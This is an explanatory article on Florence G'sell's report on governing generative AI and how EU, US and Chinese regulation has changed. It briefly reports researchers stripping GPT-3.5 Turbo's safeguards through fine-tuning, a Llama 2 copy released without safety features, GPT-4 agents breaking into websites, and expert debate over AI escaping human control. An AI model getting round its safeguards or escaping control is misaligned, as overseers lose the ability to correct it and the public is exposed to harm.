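# Florence G'sell's work on AI governance and "Regulating under Uncertainty"

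## Who is Florence G'sell, and how was "Regulating under Uncertainty" made and spread?

Florence G'sell is a French professor of private law who studies how governments regulate digital technology. She directs the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies at Stanford University. Her main work on AI is *Regulating under Uncertainty: Governance Options for Generative AI* (2024), a 460-page survey of how companies, governments and international bodies try to govern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code using patterns learned from training data. Most of its pages on national law cover the European Union, the United States and China, and it covers ten other countries more briefly. G'sell returns to problems she raised in the survey in her later work on data protection law, audits, liability and insurance.

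### From tort law to AI

G'sell graduated from Sciences Po, the Paris university for political and social sciences, and earned her doctorate in private law at Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne. Her current Stanford University biography, *Florence G'sell*, also lists admission to the Paris Bar and the French *agrégation* in private law and criminal sciences, a competitive examination through which France recruits law professors. She is on leave from her professorship at the University of Lorraine.

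Her early research was on tort law (the law of compensation for harm), court systems and comparative law. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center, introducing her at its seminar *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), dated her turn to digital law to "the past several years". She has since studied online platforms, blockchain, the metaverse and digital sovereignty. She edited or wrote books on big data and on digital justice for the French legal publisher Dalloz, and with Florian Martin-Bariteau she wrote a 2022 report for the Council of Europe on what blockchains mean for human rights and democracy. In 2021 she published a study of social networks whose French title pairs *encadrement* (oversight by law) with *auto-régulation* (self-regulation), and she later placed AI policy on a similar scale between the two.

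That study came out through the Digital, Governance and Sovereignty Chair at Sciences Po, which G'sell held from 2019 to 2025. In a 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech, *La question de la souveraineté numérique*, she linked digital sovereignty to the problem of securing technological independence. Some profiles, including Singapore Management University's *Florence G'SELL*, still list her as holding the chair, but Stanford's 2026 page and the AI & Society Institute's *Dr Florence G'sell* give 2025 as the end of her tenure.

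G'sell was a visiting professor at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center in the 2023–24 academic year and has stayed at the university since. By June 2026 she had also joined the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and she is a research affiliate of the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University. President Emmanuel Macron named her to an expert group on minors' access to screens.

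Her earlier interest in courts carried over into her work on AI. In *AI Judges* (2022), a chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that judging is very unlikely to be fully automated. She expects tasks to shift slowly and subtly between people and machines, making dispute resolution faster and cheaper. American courts already widely use risk assessment tools, which estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, while European law, and French law especially, heavily restricts them. Other software learns from past judgments and can predict a ruling or recommend one to the judge.

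In her 2021 abstract of *AI Judges*, G'sell describes the disagreement behind the chapter. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot Eliza, insisted in 1976 that people should make important decisions because machines lack compassion and wisdom. The opposing argument is that courts would be wrong to refuse tools that keep improving. G'sell doesn't fully side with either view and asks how much machines can help a court. The chapter appeared in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, so she was mainly considering tools that score defendants and predict rulings.

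G'sell's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2025), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, is darker. She derives three pillars of digital authoritarianism from the practice of China and Russia: control of information, mass surveillance, and an internet cut off from everyone else's. She then widens the term, arguing that democratic governments and the dominant technology companies can adopt the same tactics, and that the technology itself may foster a kind of authoritarianism because code is all-powerful in cyberspace. This last claim is the boldest, and she hedges it with "may". If it is right, a change of government or owner will not solve the problem. It also greatly stretches the meaning of "authoritarianism", which normally involves somebody who rules.

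### A practicum, a team and two editions

G'sell credits the work of about 30 Stanford students as her starting point for "Regulating under Uncertainty". In spring 2023 the students took a policy practicum (a course in applied policy research) on the governance of emerging technologies. At least two of them, Chris Suhler and Harith Khawaja, went on to work on the report.

G'sell is the sole named author of *Regulating under Uncertainty* (G'sell, 2024), but credits a team with the research in the acknowledgments to the July 2024 draft. Elliot Stewart examined the technology and the practices of the large AI companies, which kept changing their policies while he worked. Suhler and Ashok Ayyar, with Nikta Shahbaz, covered American federal and state rules, and Jiaying Jiang, Jasmine Shao and Sabina Nong covered China. Zeke Gillman covered seven countries and the international negotiations. Other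 contributors covered Brazil, India and Japan, and Keeheon Lee advised on South Korea.

No contributor is named for the pages on the European Union, so G'sell presumably wrote them largely herself. They are the longest section in the legal part of the book, filling about 100 pages in the draft, compared with just under 70 for the United States, fewer than 40 for China, and fewer than 60 for the ten other countries combined. She says she emphasizes the EU because the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI, contains many of the basic choices any regulator has to make. Still, the comparison is probably deepest on the EU because she knows its law best.

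Several well-known specialists commented on the text, including the Stanford lawyers Mark Lemley, Daphne Keller and Dan Ho and the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. Nathaniel Persily, co-director of the Cyber Policy Center, which published the report, also commented.

The Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the governance of technology, funded *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024). The center says on its page for the report that the institute's support for G'sell's program made the work possible. The report came out in August 2024, and the center soon replaced the first edition with a revised one, updated to September.

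Even the second edition was out of date within weeks. On September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the most powerful models. The center's summary of the second edition still describes the bill as pending.

### The report's vocabulary

G'sell spends much of the opening chapters defining the terms her comparison depends on. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. Stanford researchers coined the term in 2021, and the AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

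Foundation models and generative AI are different categories that overlap. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has many uses but generates nothing. Generative adversarial networks, the technique behind many photo filters, produce realistic images but have few other uses. A product also includes more than a model. ChatGPT is a system that combines a model with an interface and other parts.

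An *open model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. G'sell ranks openness on a six-step scale from the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems with public weights, code and data. Meta's Llama 3 is one step below fully open, because users could download the weights but not the training data or training code.

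The other terms concern who makes the rules. Under *self-regulation*, companies set their own rules and practices. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body announced by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. It issues no binding standards. G'sell calls the American variant *encouraged self-regulation*, in which the government secures voluntary commitments, as the White House did from leading AI companies in July and September 2023.

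Under *co-regulation*, government sets binding aims and works out the details with companies. The AI Act contains elements of this. Industry, public authorities, academics and civil society draft codes of practice together, and a company that signs one can use it to show that it complies with the law. Under *command-and-control regulation*, the state prescribes what companies must do and punishes breaches, and G'sell places China at this end of her scale.

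Lawyers also sort rules by when they apply. *Ex ante rules* impose duties before a product's release, such as a duty to test it. *Ex post liability*, which tort lawyers specialize in, makes somebody legally responsible for harm after it has happened.

G'sell's distinction between self-regulation and co-regulation is slightly inconsistent. She classifies the White House commitments as self-regulation because they are not binding, yet she discusses guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, under co-regulation, although they are not binding either. She seems to use two tests, whether a rule is compulsory and whether officials helped to write it, and these can lead to different classifications. This matters most for the United States, where in 2024 a good deal of federal AI policy consisted of documents that officials wrote with industry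 and could not enforce.

### Seminars, a panel and the press

G'sell presented the project at a public lunchtime seminar at the Cyber Policy Center on March 5, 2024, five months before she published it. Persily moderated, and people outside Stanford could watch live on YouTube. EU ministers had approved the AI Act a month earlier, and she used its drafting as a case study in how to write rules for a technology whose risks and potential nobody fully understands. The seminar compared only the EU and the United States.

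The main public event for the release was a panel the center held on October 28, 2024, *A Conversation: Governance Options for Generative AI* (2024), moderated by the journalist Jacob Ward. In her opening remarks, G'sell said regulators can wait for scientific consensus on the risks, or at least for a detailed risk assessment, or they can act without either. She called this "a very difficult question," according to the center's account, *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*.

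G'sell also told the audience about a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024). She granted that some details remained unclear, but used the death as an example of why regulation should be proactive. An unresolved case is weak support for a general rule, though it does show that she was not thinking only of distant catastrophes.

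Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, had seen the bill vetoed a month before. He said its purpose was to "reduce risks without hindering innovation" and promised to keep working on AI legislation. He pointed to social media, where he said weak regulation had let harm to young people's mental health build up. He expected little from Congress, which he said had made no significant progress on technology regulation in over 25 years, apart from forcing ByteDance to divest from TikTok.

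Gerard de Graaf, the EU's senior digital envoy to the United States, argued that regulation can help business. He said predictable rules build consumer trust, and a company in Europe can follow one standard across 27 member states, while American states each write their own. Janel Thamkul, deputy general counsel at Anthropic, agreed that the risks needed urgent attention and stressed transparency and public feedback. She also warned against overly cautious measures that would block beneficial uses. Persily was also on the panel, but neither the center's account nor The Stanford Daily's includes anything he said.

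According to the reported evidence, nobody on the stage opposed regulation, but they disagreed about how much was needed and which government should write it. A legislator, an official and a company lawyer, each with a stake in those questions, discussed the report, but no real opponent of G'sell's case took part.

On the day of the panel, G'sell, Gillman and Ayyar published *California's SB1047 vs EU AI Act* (2024), which compares the vetoed bill with the European law. Stanford lists Sciences Po as the outlet, so G'sell's base in Paris helped spread the work, as did her base in California. The July draft also spread on its own, and Alejandro Barros's website had a full copy by August 2024.

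Press coverage reached at least as far as India. Rohini Krishnamurthy's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, in the magazine *Down To Earth*, opens with the danger of waiting for perfect information and devotes much of its space to the United Nations resolutions and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It reports the findings without quoting any outside expert on them, and it gives G'sell's name as "Florence G".

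Teaching has spread the work more slowly. Stanford University's *Florence G'Sell* page lists her as teaching "Governing Artificial Intelligence" to law and international policy students in 2024–25. She followed it in 2025–26 with a course on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become standards elsewhere, and is due to teach that course again in spring 2027.

In *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), an interview with the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, G'sell said the report's chapter on risks had been the hardest to write. She called the subject extremely controversial, with one camp warning that AI could destroy humanity and another wanting companies left entirely free. She thought talk of AI turning against humans went rather far into futurism, but she found recent tests on making a biological weapon with AI "somewhat concerning" because she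 believed people without advanced skills could now do work that once required highly specialized researchers. The idea that scared her most was of millions of people "pouring out their lives to a machine" in a world dominated by a few technology companies that are not truly accountable.

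## What does the report say governments should do when the risks are unknown?

G'sell starts from a dilemma that comes with any new technology. Lawmakers who act aggressively against every hypothetical risk may block something useful, but if they hold back, they may lose the chance to steer the industry toward safe development. She thinks the dilemma is worse with AI than with earlier technologies because nobody knows when its greatest dangers and benefits will appear, so governments are, to some extent, "legislating in the dark".

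### The case for acting early

Both choices are harder because companies hold most of the expertise. Universities released the most machine-learning models until 2014. In 2023, companies released 51 notable models and universities released 15, according to Stanford figures that G'sell cites. A government that wants to understand the technology therefore has to ask the firms it means to regulate, and they may give slanted answers. The likely result is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are supposed to control.

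G'sell doesn't conclude that governments should leave companies to regulate themselves. Companies know the technology best and adapt fastest, but competition tempts them to put performance ahead of safety. Their promises may be only publicity if no independent body checks them. A law can create an authority with the power to demand information that companies would otherwise withhold. This is the strongest part of her case, because if a lack of information is the obstacle, governments need that power before the risks are clear.

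G'sell concludes that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information", because by then it may be too late to change the technology's course. She says they should act on what they know, share information aggressively and learn from one another's attempts, which is why she collected so many of them.

G'sell concludes that governments should not wait for perfect information before regulating AI, and hardly anyone proposes that they should. People disagree about how much evidence a given rule needs, and G'sell sets no threshold. She also concedes that early regulation can backfire. Strict duties on training data or testing might cost so much that only the largest firms could comply, and a law that fits the technology today may soon be outdated. Her argument supports a duty to report information much better than it supports a ban or a licensing system.

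G'sell also makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. She says some regulation is inescapable because somebody has to decide how existing law applies, for example whether training a model on copyrighted books infringes copyright, or who is liable when a chatbot defames someone.

### What the risks are, and who disputes them

The risk chapter in the July 2024 draft has four parts, which cover technical risks, ethical and social risks, legal risks, and risks involving the environment, the economy and society. The grouping is sometimes odd, since artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, appears in the last part alongside job losses and the water that data centers use. The risks are easier to follow in order of how well established they are.

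Some harms had already happened by 2024. G'sell describes a lawyer who relied on ChatGPT for a court filing and cited six cases that did not exist. She also cites research finding that some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, became so dependent on it that they contemplated self-harm when the company moved certain features to a paid version.

Misuse by people is a second kind of risk, and the evidence for it in 2024 varied a good deal. Fraud and sexual deepfakes were already common. For cyberattacks, G'sell relies on a study by Richard Fang and colleagues, who found that software agents running on GPT-4 could break into websites without knowing their weaknesses beforehand, while the open models of the time could not.

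G'sell cites mixed evidence on AI and biological weapons. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no science background needed only an hour to get chatbots to name four possible pandemic pathogens and suggest where to find help. But she also warns against exaggerating the danger, citing the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a May 2024 expert review that found no clear evidence that general-purpose AI helped malicious users obtain pathogens more effectively than the internet did.

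Experts disagree most sharply about loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain or stop an AI system. G'sell reports that some think it likely, some think it improbable but serious enough to plan for, and others think it very unlikely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation argued that they distract from the power of a few corporations.

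The researchers G'sell cites also disagree about the evidence. Some found that large models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack, which would make dangerous skills hard to predict. Others replied that the jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. G'sell doesn't take a side, but she points out that AI companies contribute to the debate by publishing studies of the risks while withholding much of what outsiders would need to assess them.

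### The five closing observations

G'sell ends with five observations. She makes definite recommendations on regulating the technology, testing it and enforcing the rules, but is tentative about public investment. She describes a trade-off on open models and leaves governments to resolve it.

The report says governments should regulate AI technology as well as its uses. Laws for particular sectors can adapt to AI gradually, but G'sell calls regulating the technology itself "particularly important" because legislators cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The AI Act regulates both the technology and its uses.

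This approach requires lawmakers to define the technology, and G'sell finds the Act's definition of a general-purpose model rather broad and vague. To identify the riskiest models, governments have resorted to measuring the computation used in training. The Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. G'sell notes that nobody has confirmed that the models trained with the most computation are the most dangerous.

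To support regulating AI, she also cites the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded. They are weak support because Britain set up an institute to assess advanced models while choosing not to pass an AI law.

G'sell says governments should require transparency and testing. Because the effects of generative AI are so hard to determine, she says both developers and outsiders must test models rigorously before release. The tests should cover performance, bias, serious risks and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its designers set. She regards model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, as only a first step.

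G'sell suggests giving independent auditors full access to AI models in a secure setting. This would be similar to the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. She also cites Neel Guha and colleagues, who concluded that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing each have problems, and that no regime can achieve every goal at once.

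G'sell argues that governments should treat enforcement as at least as important as legislation. Legislators cannot write detailed rules for a technology that changes this quickly. Regulators will have to keep explaining how existing rules apply to new cases, and for that they must hire AI specialists, who are scarce and expensive. G'sell also wants regulators to work closely with companies. That again raises the danger of capture, so hiring matters more than cooperation, because an agency without its own experts cannot tell when a company is misleading it.

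G'sell suggests that governments consider public investment in AI. Training the most powerful models takes huge amounts of data, scarce chips and a lot of money, which leaves the work to a few private companies. She writes that opening it to others "may require massive public investment". Her conclusions don't give a figure or explain why a publicly funded model would be safer. Such a model could also add another competitor to the race that she says tempts companies to neglect safety.

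**Governments should weigh the benefits and risks of open models.** Open models let outside researchers look for flaws, and they could stop a few firms from controlling AI the way they control search and social media. But a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with a guide to responsible use, and other developers soon published a free version without the safety features.

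A flaw is also harder to fix once an open model has spread, because each user must repair their own copy. The company behind a closed model can correct the flaw centrally.

Closed models are not safe either. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own service. Unlike the developer of an open model, OpenAI can cut off a customer who does this if it notices. G'sell says that governments "must address" the relative risks and benefits, but she doesn't say which are greater. Her restraint is reasonable, since a study by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had found too little research to establish how much risk open models add beyond existing technology. Still, the report gives little help to a legislator who has to vote on an exemption for open models.

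### Can rules prevent harms that nobody can foresee?

Three days after the Stanford panel, the researcher Bronwyn Howell published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), which starts from the same uncertainty but reaches a different conclusion. Howell was writing about the risk-based approach of the EU and the US in general, not reviewing G'sell's report.

Her argument depends on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People face uncertainty in Knight's sense when they can imagine the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, according to *Knightian uncertainty*, an article on Harvard Law School's website.

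Howell argues that risk management suits older software, which engineers built to be precise and predictable. Generative AI produces endlessly varied results, and people use it within social systems that nobody fully understands. Regulators cannot screen out harms they cannot foresee, so some harm is inevitable. She would therefore write rules for specific uses and concentrate on compensating people after they are harmed. In *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, the trade journalist Dave Pearson quotes her proposal for an insurance fund, possibly international, to pay for unexpected harms.

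A post from AEI, the American think tank that published Howell's paper, compares rules designed for older AI to the "red flag laws" of early motoring, which in Britain required someone to walk ahead of a vehicle to warn others. According to the post, such rules sacrifice benefits, may target the wrong harms and change how people behave.

Howell is right that no one can test for a harm that nobody has imagined, but people have already imagined most of the dangers on G'sell's list. Fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with weapons are uncertain in Knight's sense because their likelihood is unknown, and testing can reduce that kind of uncertainty. Howell's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a risk assessment can certify a model as safe than against a duty to investigate.

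Her alternative also requires foresight, because rules for specific uses work only if regulators can anticipate those uses, and G'sell doubts they can do that with general-purpose models. Compensation can help a fraud victim, but it can't undo a pandemic or bring an open model's weights back under control. Victims and insurers would also need records of how a company built and tested its model, so even a compensation system depends on some rules that apply before release.

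Later work supports acting early in order to learn. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if governments want policy based on evidence, their first regulatory aim should be to help people identify and study the risks. The paper lists 15 goals for doing so, and warns that industries, such as fossil fuels in the 1980s, have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build their capacity before the risks and benefits are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They support preparing early even though they expect the benefits of transformative AI to outweigh its risks.

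*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two co-authors, 2025) poses a harder challenge to G'sell's preference for regulating models. Predictive systems, such as those that score job applicants or borrowers, all help make decisions, and they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. A generative model might write a children's story, a legal brief or a piece of software, and these uses share no regulatory aim, only technical features such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. Rules for all generative models therefore end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

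Wang and Barocas also doubt that tests before release can achieve what G'sell wants. Evaluators of a hiring tool know its purpose and can compare its predictions with known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its behavior changes with the instructions and further training that later developers add. A good score on a general test may be weak evidence of how the model will perform in a hospital or a law office. Wang and Barocas recommend regulating uses and effects, relying sparingly on technical measures such as computation, and looking for safeguards at every stage that leads to a harm.

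For ordinary commercial uses, this is more convincing than G'sell's position, because a regulator can identify a hospital or an employer and hold it to rules about how it uses AI. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse. Someone planning an attack won't comply with rules about permitted uses, so the model's developer is one of the few parties a regulator can reach. DNA suppliers are another. The chatbots in the MIT exercise listed suppliers that might not screen their orders carefully, and a government could require better screening without regulating any model.

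### How much had become clearer by 2026?

In a June 2026 interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell took "catastrophic" risks more seriously than talk of extinction, which she considered close to futurism. These risks include AI that gains control of military or energy systems and falls into the wrong hands, and AI that becomes truly autonomous. She also said that users keep finding ways around safeguards.

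A direct test doesn't support G'sell's belief that AI lets unskilled people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle the matter for later ones, and a result without statistical significance doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

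G'sell's view of autonomous AI had changed little. In the 2024 draft, she called the abilities and risks of highly independent systems "largely theoretical", and in 2026 she still spoke of truly autonomous AI as something that might come. "Largely theoretical" was already a poor fit with a study she cites, in which GPT-4 agents broke into websites without step-by-step human direction. But an experiment like that only shows what a system can do when researchers set it the task, so it doesn't show whether a system would escape its users' control, which is what the experts she cites disagree about.

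## How does the report compare companies, the EU, the US and China, and what has changed since?

G'sell places governments on a continuum according to who makes the rules for AI and how binding those rules are. It runs from laissez-faire, where governments trust the market and companies to manage the risks, to command-and-control regulation. In 2024 she put the United States near the laissez-faire end, China at the opposite extreme and the European Union between them. That order still held in late 2026, but the differences were smaller. American states had passed binding laws, the EU had postponed part of its own, and researchers had found more bargaining in the Chinese system than one would expect under command-and-control regulation.

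The continuum doesn't show what the rules are for. A government can police political speech strictly and pay little attention to dangerous capabilities. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) covers the same three powers and also examines how each weighs safety against innovation, a comparison that needs a separate scale.

### Company promises

Companies are the hardest of the four to classify. G'sell writes that it would be "an overstatement" to call their individual safety measures industry-wide self-regulation. She uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which self-regulation means that firms in an industry agree to follow a common set of rules. In 2024 AI companies shared many practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but each decided for itself how far to take them.

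G'sell gives a good example in her pages on training data. Google reported filtering harmful material out of the data for its Gemini models. Meta left some in the data for Llama 2 because it feared that filtering would accidentally erase demographic groups from it. OpenAI narrowed its filters for the image generator DALL·E 3 after broader ones had biased the previous version against producing images of women. All three choices are defensible, but they don't amount to a rule, and no independent body could check whether the companies had done what they described.

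These practices still matter because lawmakers borrow from them. For example, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to do adversarial testing, which was already common in the industry.

Company leaders were asking for regulation well before the report came out. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing powerful models in May 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for mandatory safety tests that July. G'sell was suspicious, noting that Altman had also hinted in May at leaving the EU over its rules, and that the licensing he requested from Congress could protect established firms from new competitors.

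The 2026 calls for regulation are more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". G'sell had already raised this suspicion, but Sacks raises it as an opponent of regulation.

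These calls for a law support G'sell's view that voluntary promises are too weak, since the people who made the promises now say they want enforcement. But the calls aren't binding, so they don't turn company practice into self-regulation. The bigger change is that California has made some of those promises legally binding.

### The AI Act, in force and partly postponed

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, which include hiring, education, medicine and policing, are legal but must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of chatbots and image generators must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. Spam filters and video games face no specific rules.

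A model such as GPT-4 has no single intended use, so negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose models. Every developer must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the model is free and open, the developer must also write technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption, and give information to companies that build on the model.

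Models with "systemic risk" get no such exemption. Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering.

G'sell found several weak points in the Act. It doesn't make clear whether "energy consumption" means the energy used to train a model or to run it. A recital suggests that developers must respect European copyright opt-outs wherever in the world they train their models, but she doubted that this would hold, because recitals explain EU laws and don't create binding rules. She also regretted that the Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, gives researchers no right to access company data.

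The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The co-regulation that G'sell described has also begun. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice for these models, while Meta refused.

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed new dates of December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that the retreat sends "a very contradictory signal", because the EU adopts ambitious rules and then backs down for fear of Trump's reaction.

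Her criticism is fair, but the delay affects only one half of the law. The duties on models are in force, but Europe does not yet have most of the protection for people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan.

### The United States without its executive order

In 2024 G'sell described US federal policy as "encouraged self-regulation", although President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went beyond voluntary commitments. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety measures. She called the order the most significant American legal action on AI to date and considered it more technically precise than the EU's AI Act.

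It was also easy to undo. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

His administration then turned against state laws. The budget package known as the "Big Beautiful Bill" included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI until the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

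G'sell discussed that order in an interview with Renaissance Numérique. The English version appeared in June 2026, but the interview seems to date from about December 2025, because she says the order has "just been issued". She argued that a president cannot, in principle, stop states from legislating, and she expected the dispute to go to court.

Congress can override state law. G'sell explained in 2024 that it can either replace state rules altogether, which companies usually prefer, or set a minimum that states may exceed, which civil society groups prefer. This disagreement had already blocked one federal privacy bill. In her draft, G'sell was hopeful that a new privacy bill had resolved it, which would have been a good sign for AI legislation, but that bill also failed.

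The states have filled the gap unevenly. By September 2024, Utah required generative AI to disclose that it was not human, and Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by high-risk systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, describes the states as laboratories for different approaches but finds that they still disagree on key definitions and on whom the laws should cover. In August 2026, Bowen and Lölfing's *Patchwork vs Framework* still contrasted a fragmented American system with a comprehensive European one.

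G'sell uses this patchwork to defend the AI Act. She told Renaissance Numérique that her "go-to argument" in Silicon Valley is that Europe legislated early to avoid 27 different national laws. She pointed out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained about the number of American rules.

The argument supports having one law, but not any particular level of strictness. Trump also wants to end the patchwork, but with almost no rules. Countries can also enforce the same law differently. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, and G'sell herself warned in 2024 that coordinating them would be difficult.

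### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came closest to rivaling the AI Act with its bill SB 1047. The mid-2024 version would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a full shutdown before training a covered model. They would also have had to give reasonable assurance that the model couldn't help create weapons of mass destruction or cause $500 million in damage through cyberattacks.

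G'sell's draft is harsh about SB 1047, reporting the criticism that the bill was a "Procrustean attempt to regulate the technology as a whole" and could stunt useful applications because of harm a model might someday do. This is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that regulating the technology is particularly important. The two positions are compatible only if the objection is to the bill's vague terms and heavy duties, not to regulating models at all.

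G'sell and colleagues returned to the bill after Governor Newsom vetoed it, comparing it with the AI Act. In a blog post that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center quotes, G'sell stressed that Newsom had promised to work with legislators and academics to "find the appropriate path forward".

SB 1047 addressed catastrophic harm. The AI Act's "systemic risk" also covers structural discrimination, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Euronews (2024).

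They also differ in which models they cover, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could fall under some of them and not others. Their thresholds count all the operations in a training run, although a footnote in G'sell's draft defines the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

| Law | Training computation | Cost or revenue condition | Model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
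|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | None | Presumed systemic risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost above $100 million | Not covered |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | None for basic duties; annual revenue above $500 million for the full set | Not covered |

The model's training compute is five times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but if that argument fails, it must meet the extra duties. The model reaches only half of California's threshold, so its cost and the company's revenue don't matter. The final version of SB 1047 had one exception, which would have covered the model if the company had used those operations to fine-tune an already covered model at a cost of more than $10 million.

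If the company uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and pays $80 million for them, SB 53 covers the model, but SB 1047 still would not have, because the computing cost too little. A cost condition exempts small developers, but it also exempts more powerful models as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 avoids this by using a condition on the developer's revenue instead, and only for the heavier duties.

Like G'sell, Newsom doubted that the amount of computation used to train a model measures how dangerous it is. In his veto message, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. The European Commission can partly address this problem by designating a model below the EU's computation threshold as a systemic risk.

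Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Freshfields describes it as a pared-back version of SB 1047 that focuses on transparency. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish information about each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine these companies up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow their own framework.

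This moves the United States along G'sell's continuum. Companies still write their own safety policies, as they did in 2024, but a large developer that ignores its policy now breaks the law. That is closer to co-regulation than to encouraged self-regulation. The approach is also cautious, because a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less, and $1 million is trivial for these firms.

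### How much does Beijing command?

G'sell found in 2024 that China had some of the world's most extensive AI rules. It had regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI services in 2023. Providers must uphold "socialist values", verify users' identities, label synthetic content and retrain models that produce illegal material. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.

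Under a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, a provider must not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal or unhealthy information". The provider must then check at least 4,000 random samples from the whole collection by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. G'sell concluded that Chinese lawmakers left little room for self-regulation or co-regulation.

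She has since softened that view. She told Renaissance Numérique that, beyond the binding rules on surveillance, the Chinese model is "quite flexible", with non-binding guides and extensive dialogue between regulators and companies. Her own evidence included signs of this. The authorities revised the 2024 standard after publishing a draft for comment. That same month, a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay compensation for copyright infringement but warned against putting "excessive obligations" on providers.

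Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu go further, arguing that companies and society help shape China's AI safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. Chen calls the picture of total state control a "stereotypical narrative". She told Northeastern Global News (2026) that developers impose rules on themselves partly to avoid trouble with the censors and partly because parents object when children see harmful content.

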